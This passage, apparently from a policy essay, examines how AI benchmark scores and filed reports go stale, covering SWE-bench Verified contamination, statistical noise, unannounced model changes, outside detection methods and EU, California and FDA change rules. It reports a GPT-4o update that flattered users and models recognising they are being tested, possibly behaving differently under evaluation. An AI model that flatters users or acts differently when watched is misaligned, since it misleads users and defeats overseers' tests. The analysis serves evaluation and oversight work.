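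In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, improved its tools and raised its token limits for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores then rose significantly, although the models were the same. Epoch AI also skips 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, but dropping them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard only from 59.9 percent to 59.8.

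Another setting is the reasoning budget, which controls how much reasoning a model does on each question. Wang and colleagues tested it on short questions, and changing it had a significant effect in only one of their eight comparisons, where the score moved by 2.2 points. The budget probably matters more on long tasks, which give a model time to check and correct its work.

Sometimes two scores differ only because the metric was defined differently. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is calculated by dividing the model's total error by the length of the text and raising *e* to the result. Some programs count length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words, although the total error is identical. A template can fix this in one line by specifying the unit of length.

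Defining failure in a standard way is harder. The voting test found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions. A study by Forum AI put the figure for election questions at nearly 36 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that when The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, they failed to name the congressional district 48 percent of the time. The tests covered different chatbots, questions and months, so all three figures can be right, and a field called "election error rate" could hold any of them.

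### When a three-point gap is noise

Even a perfectly documented score is an estimate. The county chatbot answered 80 percent of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different set of similar questions, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The usual 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 76.5 to 83.5 percent. If a rival chatbot scores 83 percent on another 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, because it combines the uncertainty in both scores. The 3-point gap is therefore only 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good chatbots would differ by at least that much more than one time in five. Each chatbot would need to answer about 1,300 questions for a 3-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual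 standard.

The questions often aren't independent, which increases the standard error. If the 500 questions consist of ten about each of 50 counties, and the chatbot either has a county's current rules or doesn't, the test is closer to one with 50 questions. The standard error could be as high as 5.7 points.

None of this arithmetic accounts for mistakes in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key. A longer test makes the result more precise but doesn't correct those mistakes.

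### How a benchmark expires

SWE-bench Verified was a strong candidate for a standard field. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 from a set of 1,699, each reviewed by three expert software engineers. Most leading developers reported their scores on it. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores and advised others to stop too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that the grading was often wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests rejected solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation".

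That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent. The best reported score had already reached 80.9 percent, leaving little room for real progress.

The other reason is that the problems and solutions had leaked into training data, so a higher score could reflect memorization instead of better programming. Both come from public code that developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly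 impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI's audit is more credible because it implicates OpenAI's own models along with its competitors', and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a regulator had required this score in 2025, developers could still be filing it accurately every quarter, even though it lost its meaning once the answers became training material. True entries in mortgage files also lost their meaning, but because lenders changed how they chose borrowers. OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks, but even those leaks mean that this score may lose its meaning too.

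A model can also recognize that it is being tested. While solving one of the leaked problems, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Any programmer might guess that, and the remark doesn't prove that the model would have written different code for a customer. Test awareness is a more serious problem in a hazard test, because the model might refuse a request that it would grant to an ordinary user. The field would then give the correct test result but misrepresent how the product behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the things a test report should cover. A developer can report whether it looked for signs of test awareness, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

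### Attaching the conditions and the individual answers

An obvious reply is that a record can include the context for each field. Every Eval Ever, the shared format for test results, already includes who ran the test, the settings they used and how they accessed the model. It also allows a second file with every question and answer.

That second file is the closest AI equivalent of loan-level data, because a test score is an average, like a pool's average credit score. Suppose systems A and B take the same 500-question test, as do systems C and D. In each pair, one system scores 80 percent and the other 83 percent.

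| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 350 | 395 |
| Only the 80% system right | 50 | 5 |
| Only the 83% system right | 65 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 80 |
| Standard error of the 3-point gap | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

Questions that both systems get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. A and B disagree on 115 questions and split them almost evenly, so the gap between them could easily be luck. C and D disagree on 25, and D is right on 20 of those. That gap is three standard errors, strong evidence that D is better on questions like these. The two pairs have the same overall scores, so a reader needs the individual answers to see this difference.

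Individual answers can also expose broken tests. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each answer with the official results. In one benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite following the same recipe. In another, a model had scored zero because its recorded answers were blank. The comparison couldn't always identify the cause of a mismatch, but the averages alone would have hidden these problems.

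The main weakness of this reply is that testers seldom record the conditions. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats and calculated how often each field was filled in, weighting every format equally.

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Name of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
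| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how random the answers are) | 23% |

If every result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown for 98 percent of them. It would therefore be hard to use most published results to settle a dispute over access like the one about the voting test.

Reuel and colleagues found the same problem in a database of about 102,000 results, which draws on Every Eval Ever. In it, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and independent testers had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while independent testers supplied 16.6 percent.

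In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organization had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Chance probably explains few of these gaps, because testers of the same model usually use the same questions, and Wang and colleagues found that repeated API runs agreed on whether an answer was right 96.9 percent of the time. But these cases are a small and perhaps unusual sample, since 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one organization.

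A law could require developers to report the missing settings. Publishing the individual answers is harder, because models could be trained on the public questions and solutions, which would help ruin the test. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and writing new problems in private. Similarly, mortgage investors can see borrowers' zip codes only after agreeing to conditions. For AI tests, the public could get the scores and settings, and regulators and approved researchers could also get the individual answers.

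### Which fields are ready

A regulator could require most of the facts of record now: the system's version, release date, base model, access path and permitted tools. The company already has this information, some existing laws require parts of it, and two companies could easily report it the same way. Withdrawals would be just as simple to report. Training cut-offs need an agreed definition first. A regulator could also require an incident's date and the system version involved, but not yet its severity, because companies would rate similar incidents differently.

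So far, measured properties can be reported only as descriptions of particular tests. The template could have fields for the test's name and version, who ran it and when, how they accessed the system, the settings, the number of questions and the score, without making every developer use the same benchmark. Two scores would be comparable only if they came from the same test under the same conditions. The template should also have a code for "not tested", like the European codes for missing loan data, so that a customer could at least count the systems that nobody had tested for a given hazard.

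For narrow tasks with official answers, a regulator could go further and test the systems itself. For example, election offices publish registration deadlines, so the regulator could write new questions before each election and ask every voter-information chatbot through the interface voters use. This wouldn't work for a general "safety score", which has no official answers to check against.

Lenders and investors can use millions of past loans to check whether a low credit score or a high loan-to-value ratio predicts default. Better test reports would not make an equivalent check possible for AI, because AI systems have no single outcome like default. The harm from a wrong voting deadline, for example, has little in common with the harm from a bad triage decision. With the fields that are ready, a regulator could find every product still running on a withdrawn model, but could not rank those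 products by how dangerous they are.

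## How do AI systems change after release, and what does that do to a filed report?

Loans, like AI systems, change over time. Borrowers miss payments, servicers extend loans or lower the interest rate, and a home buyer sometimes takes over the seller's mortgage. But a loan is a contract, so neither side can rewrite it alone, and the issuer doesn't usually rewrite it. The likely changes are also familiar enough that regulators could write fields for them in advance.

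Tax law gives servicers another reason to leave healthy mortgages alone. Many mortgage trusts are REMICs, a legal form that avoids corporate tax. If a servicer significantly modifies a loan in a REMIC, the IRS treats it as a new loan that replaced the old one, which can lead to tax penalties. The Tax Adviser lists four exceptions: changes because of an actual or foreseeable default, a new borrower taking over the loan, the waiver of certain clauses about selling or borrowing against the property, and an interest rate switch that the contract already allows. Mortgage finance therefore has a short list of expected changes and a rule for when a changed loan counts as a different one.

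An AI company can usually change its product without asking its customers. The changes come in at least seven kinds:

| Change | Who makes it | Who can see it | Fields it can make wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Developer, or a company that hosts the model | That company; outsiders only by testing | Version, base model, training cut-off, all test scores |
| Edited instructions | Deployer | Deployer; users rarely | Fingerprint of instructions, accuracy, refusals |
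| New tools or memory | Deployer | Users, if it appears as a feature | Permitted tools, accuracy, hazard tests |
| Altered filters | Developer or deployer | Whoever runs the filter; users notice some refusals | Refusals, hazard tests |
| Routing between models | Company that runs the service | Users, if the company tells them | Base model, all test scores |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Deployer | Deployer; the developer if it hosts the training | Base model, all test scores |
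| New uses, same technology | Users | Whoever holds the usage records | Intended use, incident rates, relevance of every test |

### New weights under an old name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a test of whether 1,000 numbers were prime, half of which were, accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent. The June version called nearly every number composite, so it got about half of them right. It had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to work step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Over the same period, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 percent to 76.2 percent, so an old score can be too low or too high.

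The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change in behavior look like a loss of ability. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really testing whether a number was prime.

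Chen and colleagues still found the drop after adding their own composite numbers, probably because these were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had used. Chen's team drew them at random, so most were divisible by two, three or five, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. Much of the March version's 84 percent score may have come from recognizing even numbers as composite.

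Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper hadn't shown a loss of ability. But this doesn't help someone who relies on a filed score, because the score describes how the system behaves. They also pointed out that software built on a model can break when the model's behavior changes, even if the ability is still there.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

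OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company edited the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a person using "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. Quarterly reports could have omitted the whole episode, just as a car loan can appear current again after the servicer postpones the missed payments.

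More frequent reports might not have helped either. OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI could have filed complete and accurate test results on the day of the update without revealing the problem.

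### Instructions, tools and memory

A product can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the tool faster. It reversed this on April 7.
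- On March 26, it introduced a bug in how the tool remembered its work. The tool was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Instead it discarded reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. It removed this on April 20.

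None of the changes affected the API, so a developer's model record could have stayed accurate while the record for Claude Code became wrong. This supports keeping separate records for models and systems.

Anthropic had tested the third change, a single new line of instructions, for several weeks and found no decline. A broader set of tests, run after the complaints, included one that showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A company that reran only its original tests would have concluded in good faith that its filed scores were still correct.

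Companies don't always authorize changes to their AI systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 involving altered instructions in the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A rule that requires developers to report their decisions to change a system would miss changes like these until somebody noticed the effects.

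New tools can make an AI system perform better than its old report shows. If the county in the earlier example connects its voter chatbot to an official list of deadlines, the chatbot's accuracy will probably rise above the 80 percent on file. But the connection could also let the chatbot expose voters' addresses, a risk that testers had no reason to check for earlier.

### Filters and routing in Claude Fable 5

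In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic told users whenever this happened and said it affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

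The share could be far higher on a single test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a testing company, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

The two scores differ by 37.62 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have answered at least that share of the questions and supplied about two fifths of the correct answers. Both scores are valid but describe different systems. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, while the API refused flagged requests unless the customer had turned on the fallback. A record with "Claude Fable 5" in the base-model field and a single score would mislead at least one of these groups of customers.

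Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers found the policy in the product's 319-page system card and objected within hours, and Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. The episode supports written disclosure, since people would have been unlikely to discover such a rare intervention by using the product.

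But the configuration described in the system card was soon out of date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a retrained hacking filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flagged harmless programming requests more often. On August 7 Anthropic also changed the biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. By then the fallback model was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

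Both announcements describe new filters, not a new Fable model. Still, a hospital that had tested Fable 5 on medical questions in June would have needed to test it again in August. More of its questions would probably have reached Fable 5, and a different model would have answered the rest. The hospital couldn't have told from its June results how the two changes together would affect its score.

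Requests can also go to the wrong place by accident, so even an honest company may not know that its report is wrong. Anthropic had three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

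### Fine-tuning and new uses

A deployer that fine-tunes a model trains it further on examples of its own. If the county trains its chatbot on old emails from the election office, it may only want the answers to sound like the office's staff. But this kind of training typically alters weights throughout the model, so it can also change how the chatbot handles requests that appear nowhere in the emails, such as whom to vote for. Qi and colleagues put the warning in the title of a 2024 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

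The developer's report would then no longer describe the county's chatbot, and the developer might not know about the training unless it happened on the developer's own servers.

Sometimes only the way people use a system changes. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The results of math and programming tests were still accurate, but those tests no longer covered some of the uses that mattered most. Mortgages have a milder version of this problem when a borrower moves out and rents the house to someone else. Only the occupancy field becomes wrong, and lenders already know how that change affects the risk. With a chatbot, the developer may have no test for the new use, and outsiders can't see how common it is without the company's records.

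### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can now detect many unannounced changes with little effort. The simplest way is to compare a model's answers from two different times. *You've Changed* (2025) shows that statistics as basic as word counts and the share of long words can reveal whether two batches of answers came from the same model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a more sensitive signal. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints, each offering one model from one provider, every hour for more than four months. They averaged each token's log probability over 24 readings and compared it with the average over the next 24:

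*S* = the average, across tokens, of |earlier mean − later mean|

Suppose the most likely first tokens are "Hello" and "Hi", and their mean log probabilities move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.70 and −0.95. The differences are 0.20 and 0.25, so *S* is 0.225. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

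They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company hosting such a model can still alter it or the software that runs it, though customers might expect these models to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

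They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in the equivalent of 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, we would expect about six, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent. So a provider can apparently keep a model stable if it wants to, at least on the API and apart from changes too small for this test to count.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. The follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's ordinary output. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token of the reply are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other even with randomness at its minimum. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then writes the same token every time.

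Using this method, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

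Other researchers check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from an API among several answers from a trusted copy of the advertised open-weight model. If the models match, the API's answer should be equally likely to take any rank. In simulated tests, the method could detect when a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 had replaced the original. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, could detect a substitution that affected only 10 percent of requests. Its test needed a few hundred requests and cost cents, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 endpoints that served the advertised model.

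These methods are good enough to catch many companies that file one model and serve another, but they can't correct the report. The log-probability test can't distinguish new weights from new instructions or different hardware, and a change in how a model responds to "x" doesn't show whether it has become worse at answering questions about voting. The test is cheap partly because it measures so little. At the prices the researchers used, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions.

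### One change, many doubtful scores

Each field in a loan record describes a separate, known property, so when a servicer extends a car loan, everyone can tell which values have changed.

Test scores can't be separated in this way, because accuracy, refusals and hazard results all depend on the same weights, instructions, tools and filters. If the county adds the line "Keep answers under 50 words" to its chatbot's instructions, the fingerprint in the record will no longer match, so a reader will know something has changed. But the chatbot might now leave out an exception to a deadline, refuse fewer requests, or behave almost as before. The reader can't tell from the record which scores, if any, are now wrong.

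The county would have to run the tests again to find out. If the record has 20 scores and the county wants to detect a change of three percentage points in each, it would need about 1,300 questions per score, as in the earlier calculation, or 26,000 questions after a one-line edit. Asking the same questions before and after the edit would reduce that number. But if the county used the usual 5 percent standard for each score, it should still expect one false alarm on average when nothing had changed. The tests would also cover only the problems someone had thought to look for, which in OpenAI's case did not include flattery.

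Several fields in a loan record can also become outdated at once. If a borrower loses a job, the income, the debt-to-income ratio and perhaps the credit score on file are no longer accurate. But the servicer will still record whether the next payment arrives, because collecting payments is its job. The county has no comparable monthly check on its chatbot, so it will find out that the chatbot has started giving the wrong deadline only if someone tests it again or a voter notices.

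## Can reporting rules keep up with a system that changes?

Reporting rules can keep up with changes to a system's components, since a company can publish a new version number as soon as it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Not every test score can be kept current, because rerunning the tests takes longer than editing a line of instructions, but the company can at least report which version each score came from.

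Regulators have four basic designs to choose from:

| Design | Example | When outsiders learn of a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at fixed intervals | Monthly car-loan files | At the next report | Misses changes that the company reverses in between |
| Reports triggered by a change | EU Code of Practice | Around the time of the change | The company decides which changes count |
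| Changes approved in advance | US rules for medical software | They can know the limits beforehand and get details afterward | Covers only changes that someone foresaw |
| Continuous publication | Changelogs that some companies keep | Almost immediately | New version data can appear beside old test scores |

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per month, and that a deployer files an accurate report every *T* months. The chance that nothing has changed *t* months after a report is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time with at least one unreported change:

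share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*)

| Reporting interval | 5 changes a year | 2 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 43% | 83% |
| Monthly | 18% | 57% |
| Weekly | 5% | 20% |
| Daily | Under 1% | 3% |

The rate of two changes a month is invented, but Anthropic made the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code at about that pace. Five a year is roughly how often OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o under the same name. Outside researchers detected an average of just 0.86 changes a year on API endpoints, and at that rate quarterly reports would be out of date only 10 percent of the time.

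The formula also assumes that the deployer publishes each report immediately. American car-loan issuers have 15 days to file. With the same delay and two changes to the system a month, monthly reports would be out of date 84 percent of the time, about as often as quarterly reports published without delay.

Other assumptions make the figures too high. The formula treats changes as independent, but real ones often come in bursts. One report can cover three changes that arrive in the same week, so the share is lower than if they were spread evenly. The formula also treats every change as permanent, but when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, the old test results became accurate again.

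Researchers use the same assumption of random changes to decide how often a search engine should revisit a webpage. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), a survey of that research, criticizes the assumption for treating every page as changing, even pages that almost never do. AI systems also change at different rates, so a single reporting interval would be too long for some and require needless reports from others.

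### What existing rules count as a change

Consider three changes to the hospital's triage assistant. The AI company replaces the rented model with one that has new weights, the hospital adds the instruction "Keep answers under 50 words", or the hospital gives the assistant a tool for ordering blood tests. Existing rules would treat them roughly like this:

| Change | EU AI Act: "substantial modification" | EU Code of Practice: report update | SB 53: "substantially modified" model |
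|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Depends on the original assessment and the effect | Yes, if the change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Probably, if the change is large |
| Edited instructions | Only if compliance or purpose changes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| New tool | Likely, unless planned | Possibly, if the developer knows and the change is material | Probably not |

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment even if only its current user will keep using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. These rules start to apply to the triage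 assistant in December 2027.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a vendor that replaces the model inside a hiring tool with a newer version. Even if the tool's accuracy changes significantly, how the law treats the change depends partly on which changes the vendor anticipated in its first assessment. This gives vendors a reason to describe their plans broadly. The blood-test tool is an easier case because it adds a new function. The 50-word limit could count if it made the assistant leave out warning signs, but the hospital would have to test the assistant to find out.

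Under all three rules, a company may have to do much of the work of a new report before it knows whether the report is required. In the EU, it also has little to measure the results against. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was available, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Under EU product law, a manufacturer that modifies a product has to repeat only the tests that the modification affects. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but it helps much less with an AI system, where changing one line of instructions could affect every score.

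A system can get worse even when nobody changes it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses those scores to set how readily it raises an alarm afterward. The first program's vendor retrains it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable. The retraining was part of an approved plan and the alarm program has not changed, so perhaps neither vendor has to report a substantial modification.

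The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the best trigger of the three. It covers models that pose systemic risk and whose developers signed the code's safety chapter. Before releasing such a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer.

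If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behavior haven't changed or the developer will replace it with a more capable one within a month. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed in the report. The developer normally sends the update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

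It makes sense to use both a trigger and a deadline, because the six-month update can catch the combined effect of changes that were each too small to report. But the code is about large-scale harms, so a new model could give worse triage advice without undermining the developer's case that it won't help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer must include its own standard instructions in the report, yet editing them doesn't automatically require an update.

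California's SB 53 is the vaguest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't appear to define "substantially modified", but new instructions and tools probably don't count because they don't change the model's weights. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust some of the law's definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

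AB 2013, California's law on training data, has a more useful trigger. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) notes that it applies to a substantial modification of a "system or service". AB 2013 defines this as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, which could include a new tool. But the report covers only the training data, which a new tool usually doesn't affect.

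A better rule would require a short notice of every change to the weights, instructions, tools or filters. The company would still decide how much to retest, but outsiders would know that something had changed and could question that decision.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, lets a manufacturer get future changes approved along with the original product. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies it to devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

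- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that the manufacturer expects from each.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test the changes, and what results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A manufacturer that follows its plan can release the new version without another application. If it departs from the plan, it will probably need a new application first, and selling the changed device without one is generally illegal. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about the plan and each change that affects how they use the device, for example in a version history.

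The main benefit of reporting over prior authorization is speed. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorize an AI device in 2024. A chatbot that changed twice a month would change about 11 times in that time.

Only 28 of the 168 devices authorized that year (16.7 percent) had a plan. The FDA didn't finalize its guidance until that December, so this figure is weak evidence that manufacturers dislike the idea. The study counted plans but didn't follow what happened to the devices, so it can't show whether the plans kept patients safe.

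One example is Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an update that the manufacturer developed under such a plan. The original version used only the scan. The new one also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the original if any of these are missing.

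The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data the developers had not used for training. The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 for the old one. It also correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These differences are too small to establish that the new version is better, but the researchers only had to show that it wasn't much worse. The plan set the limit at a drop of 10 percentage points, and the plausible change in the detection rate ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1.

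Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the result may not hold for newer scanners. Still, the test had an agreed pass mark, and surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for about 95 percent of patients. A triage assistant could have a similar test if doctors reviewed a fixed set of cases.

A general chatbot would be much harder to cover. The manufacturer would have to know in advance which changes it wanted and which problems to test for. OpenAI's required tests didn't measure flattery, so a plan built on them would have allowed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

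The EU has a similar exception for changes that a system makes as it continues to learn. These don't count as substantial if the provider planned for them and assessed them at the start, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. But most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products carry out their own conformity assessments, so a company selling a hiring tool in the EU can usually approve its own plan, while a medical-device maker has to persuade the FDA that its plan is narrow enough.

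### What a live report needs

Continuous publication would work best for the facts of record, such as the base model and the permitted tools. Each configuration needs a unique version identifier. The company's software can create one by calculating a fingerprint for each of the weights, instructions, tool settings and filters, then combining the fingerprints into a single code that changes whenever any of these components does. If another company hosts the model, the deployer needs that host to supply the model's fingerprint.

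Companies often try a new version on some users first, so two versions may be running at once. The record should list both and the share of requests each handles. The system could also attach the version code to every answer, so a doctor who reports a bad answer can identify which version produced it.

A change log links the versions. Here is an invented one for the county's voter chatbot:

| Date | Version | Change | Accuracy on voting rules |
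|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 2.3 | Release | 80%, tested on 2.3 |
| October 14 | 2.3.1 | Instruction added: answers under 50 words | 80%, tested on 2.3; retest due |
| October 15 | 2.3.1 | None | 76%, tested on 2.3.1 |
| October 16 | 2.3 | Instruction removed | 80%, tested on 2.3 |

On October 14 the county doesn't yet know how accurate the new version is. The entry is still true, because it labels the 80 percent as a score for the earlier version. If the county removes the instruction and everything else is the same, the original code and score apply again.

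The county also needs fixed regression tests, which ask the system the same questions before and after each change. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 3 percent of answers changed between right and wrong when the same questions were run again through the API. If an edit to the county's chatbot raised this to 5 percent, a 3-point change in accuracy would be statistically significant with about 210 questions, compared with about 1,300 if each version had its own set. For 20 scores, reusing the questions would cut the total from 26,000 to 4,200.

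Reused test questions can leak into training data, so the county should keep them private and replace some each year. If it runs the old and new sets on the same version of the chatbot, it can tell whether a later drop in scores comes from the chatbot or from harder questions.

Finally, the company should sign each entry with a digital key so that readers can check who filed it and whether anyone has altered it since. If each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before, the company can't delete a bad week from the middle of the log unnoticed. A signature doesn't make an entry true, since Tricolor's executives could have signed a file full of invented car payments.

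### The costs of frequent reporting

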